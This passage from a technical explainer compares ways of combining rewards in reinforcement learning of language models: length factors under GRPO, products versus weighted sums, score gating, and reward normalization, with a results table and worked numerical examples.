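where the average is over the group of responses to the same prompt. With their chosen α of 0.33, a response of average length keeps about 75% of its reward, and one twice as long keeps about 60%. The table compares this method with ordinary GRPO training on a mathematics competition and a chatbot benchmark. Length is in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

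| Test | Method | Score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | Ordinary GRPO | 57.1 | 11,079 |
| | With length factor | 60.1 | 7,923 |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | Ordinary GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 |
| | With length factor | 92.8 | 1,178 |

Li and colleagues also tried adding a reward for short responses, and performance on the task fell with every weight they tested. GRPO's standardization helps explain this. If all the responses in a group are wrong, their rewards differ only in the bonus for brevity, so the bonus has full effect however small its weight. If the rewards are multiplied instead, every wrong response gets 0 and length has no effect. Length is also the only difference when all the responses are right, so they remove such groups from training.

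This is a fair argument against an unconditional bonus, but not against every sum. Developers can instead restrict the bonus to correct responses. If R is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, S is a brevity score and λ is its weight, the reward is R + λRS, which equals the product R(1 + λS).

Li and colleagues' method does not extend to raw reward-model scores, although they state that it extends to "arbitrary reward scales". If two responses both score −2, the method gives −1.5 to the one of average length and −1.2 to the one twice as long, so the longer response has the higher reward. Li and colleagues avoid this problem in their chat experiments by first subtracting the score of a reference response and applying the sigmoid function, as Wang and colleagues do before taking logarithms. They describe this as a way to make training more stable, but it also supplies the positive numbers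 and the zero that multiplication needs.

Sometimes a developer wants to multiply without letting any one factor reduce the reward to 0, because a fault matters but doesn't make a response worthless. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) identifies four kinds of poor reasoning step, such as redundant or mistaken ones. For each kind, it multiplies the reward by 1 − λr, where r is the share of steps of that kind and λ is less than 1. If λ is 0.5, even a response in which every step is redundant keeps half its reward. The shares are on an absolute scale, so the developer only has to defend the choice of λ.

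Gates can also compare one score with another. In *CONCUR* (2026), each task has a primary score between 0 and 1, such as the share of tests that a program passes. If this score is below 0.5, it caps certain secondary scores. A program that passes 40% of its tests can get at most 0.4 for being short, even if its length alone would earn 0.9. The rule takes the minimum of the two scores, so their levels must be comparable. Rescaling both to run from 0 to 1 doesn't ensure that 0.4 means the same on each. The issue doesn't arise for mathematics problems, because the primary score is either 0 or 1 and the secondary score therefore counts in full or not at all.

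### Weights and their units

The usual alternative to multiplication is a weighted sum, such as w₁ × helpfulness + w₂ × safety. Each score can have its own arbitrary zero, but the weights depend on the units of the scores. If a new reward model doubles all the helpfulness scores, we have to halve w₁ to keep the same ranking. "Safety has twice the weight of helpfulness" therefore has no definite meaning until we know how large a point is on each scale. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) lists sensitivity to scale among the main weaknesses of weighted sums.

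A weighted sum needs an exchange rate between points on different scores, which the weights provide. Exponents play a similar role in a product but have no units. In helpfulness × safety², a 1% rise in safety is worth about as much as a 2% rise in helpfulness, whatever the units. But percentages depend on where zero is on each scale, so a product needs a natural zero for each score.

A common way to set the exchange rate is to divide each score by its standard deviation. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) does this for two rewards, one for covering the right topics and one for having the right length, and then doubles the weight for topics. The 2 now means that one standard deviation in the topic reward counts as much as two in the length reward. But the researchers estimated the standard deviations from about 5% of the training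 data. If that sample had contained summaries of more varied length, each point of the length reward would have counted for less.

Under GRPO, developers can set an exchange rate between rewards without realizing it. *MO-GRPO* (2025) shows that if they add several rewards and then standardize the total, the rewards that vary most have the most influence. *MO-GRPO* standardizes the rewards separately before adding them, which removes this accidental weighting. Developers still have to decide whether a typical difference in one reward should count as much as a typical difference in another.
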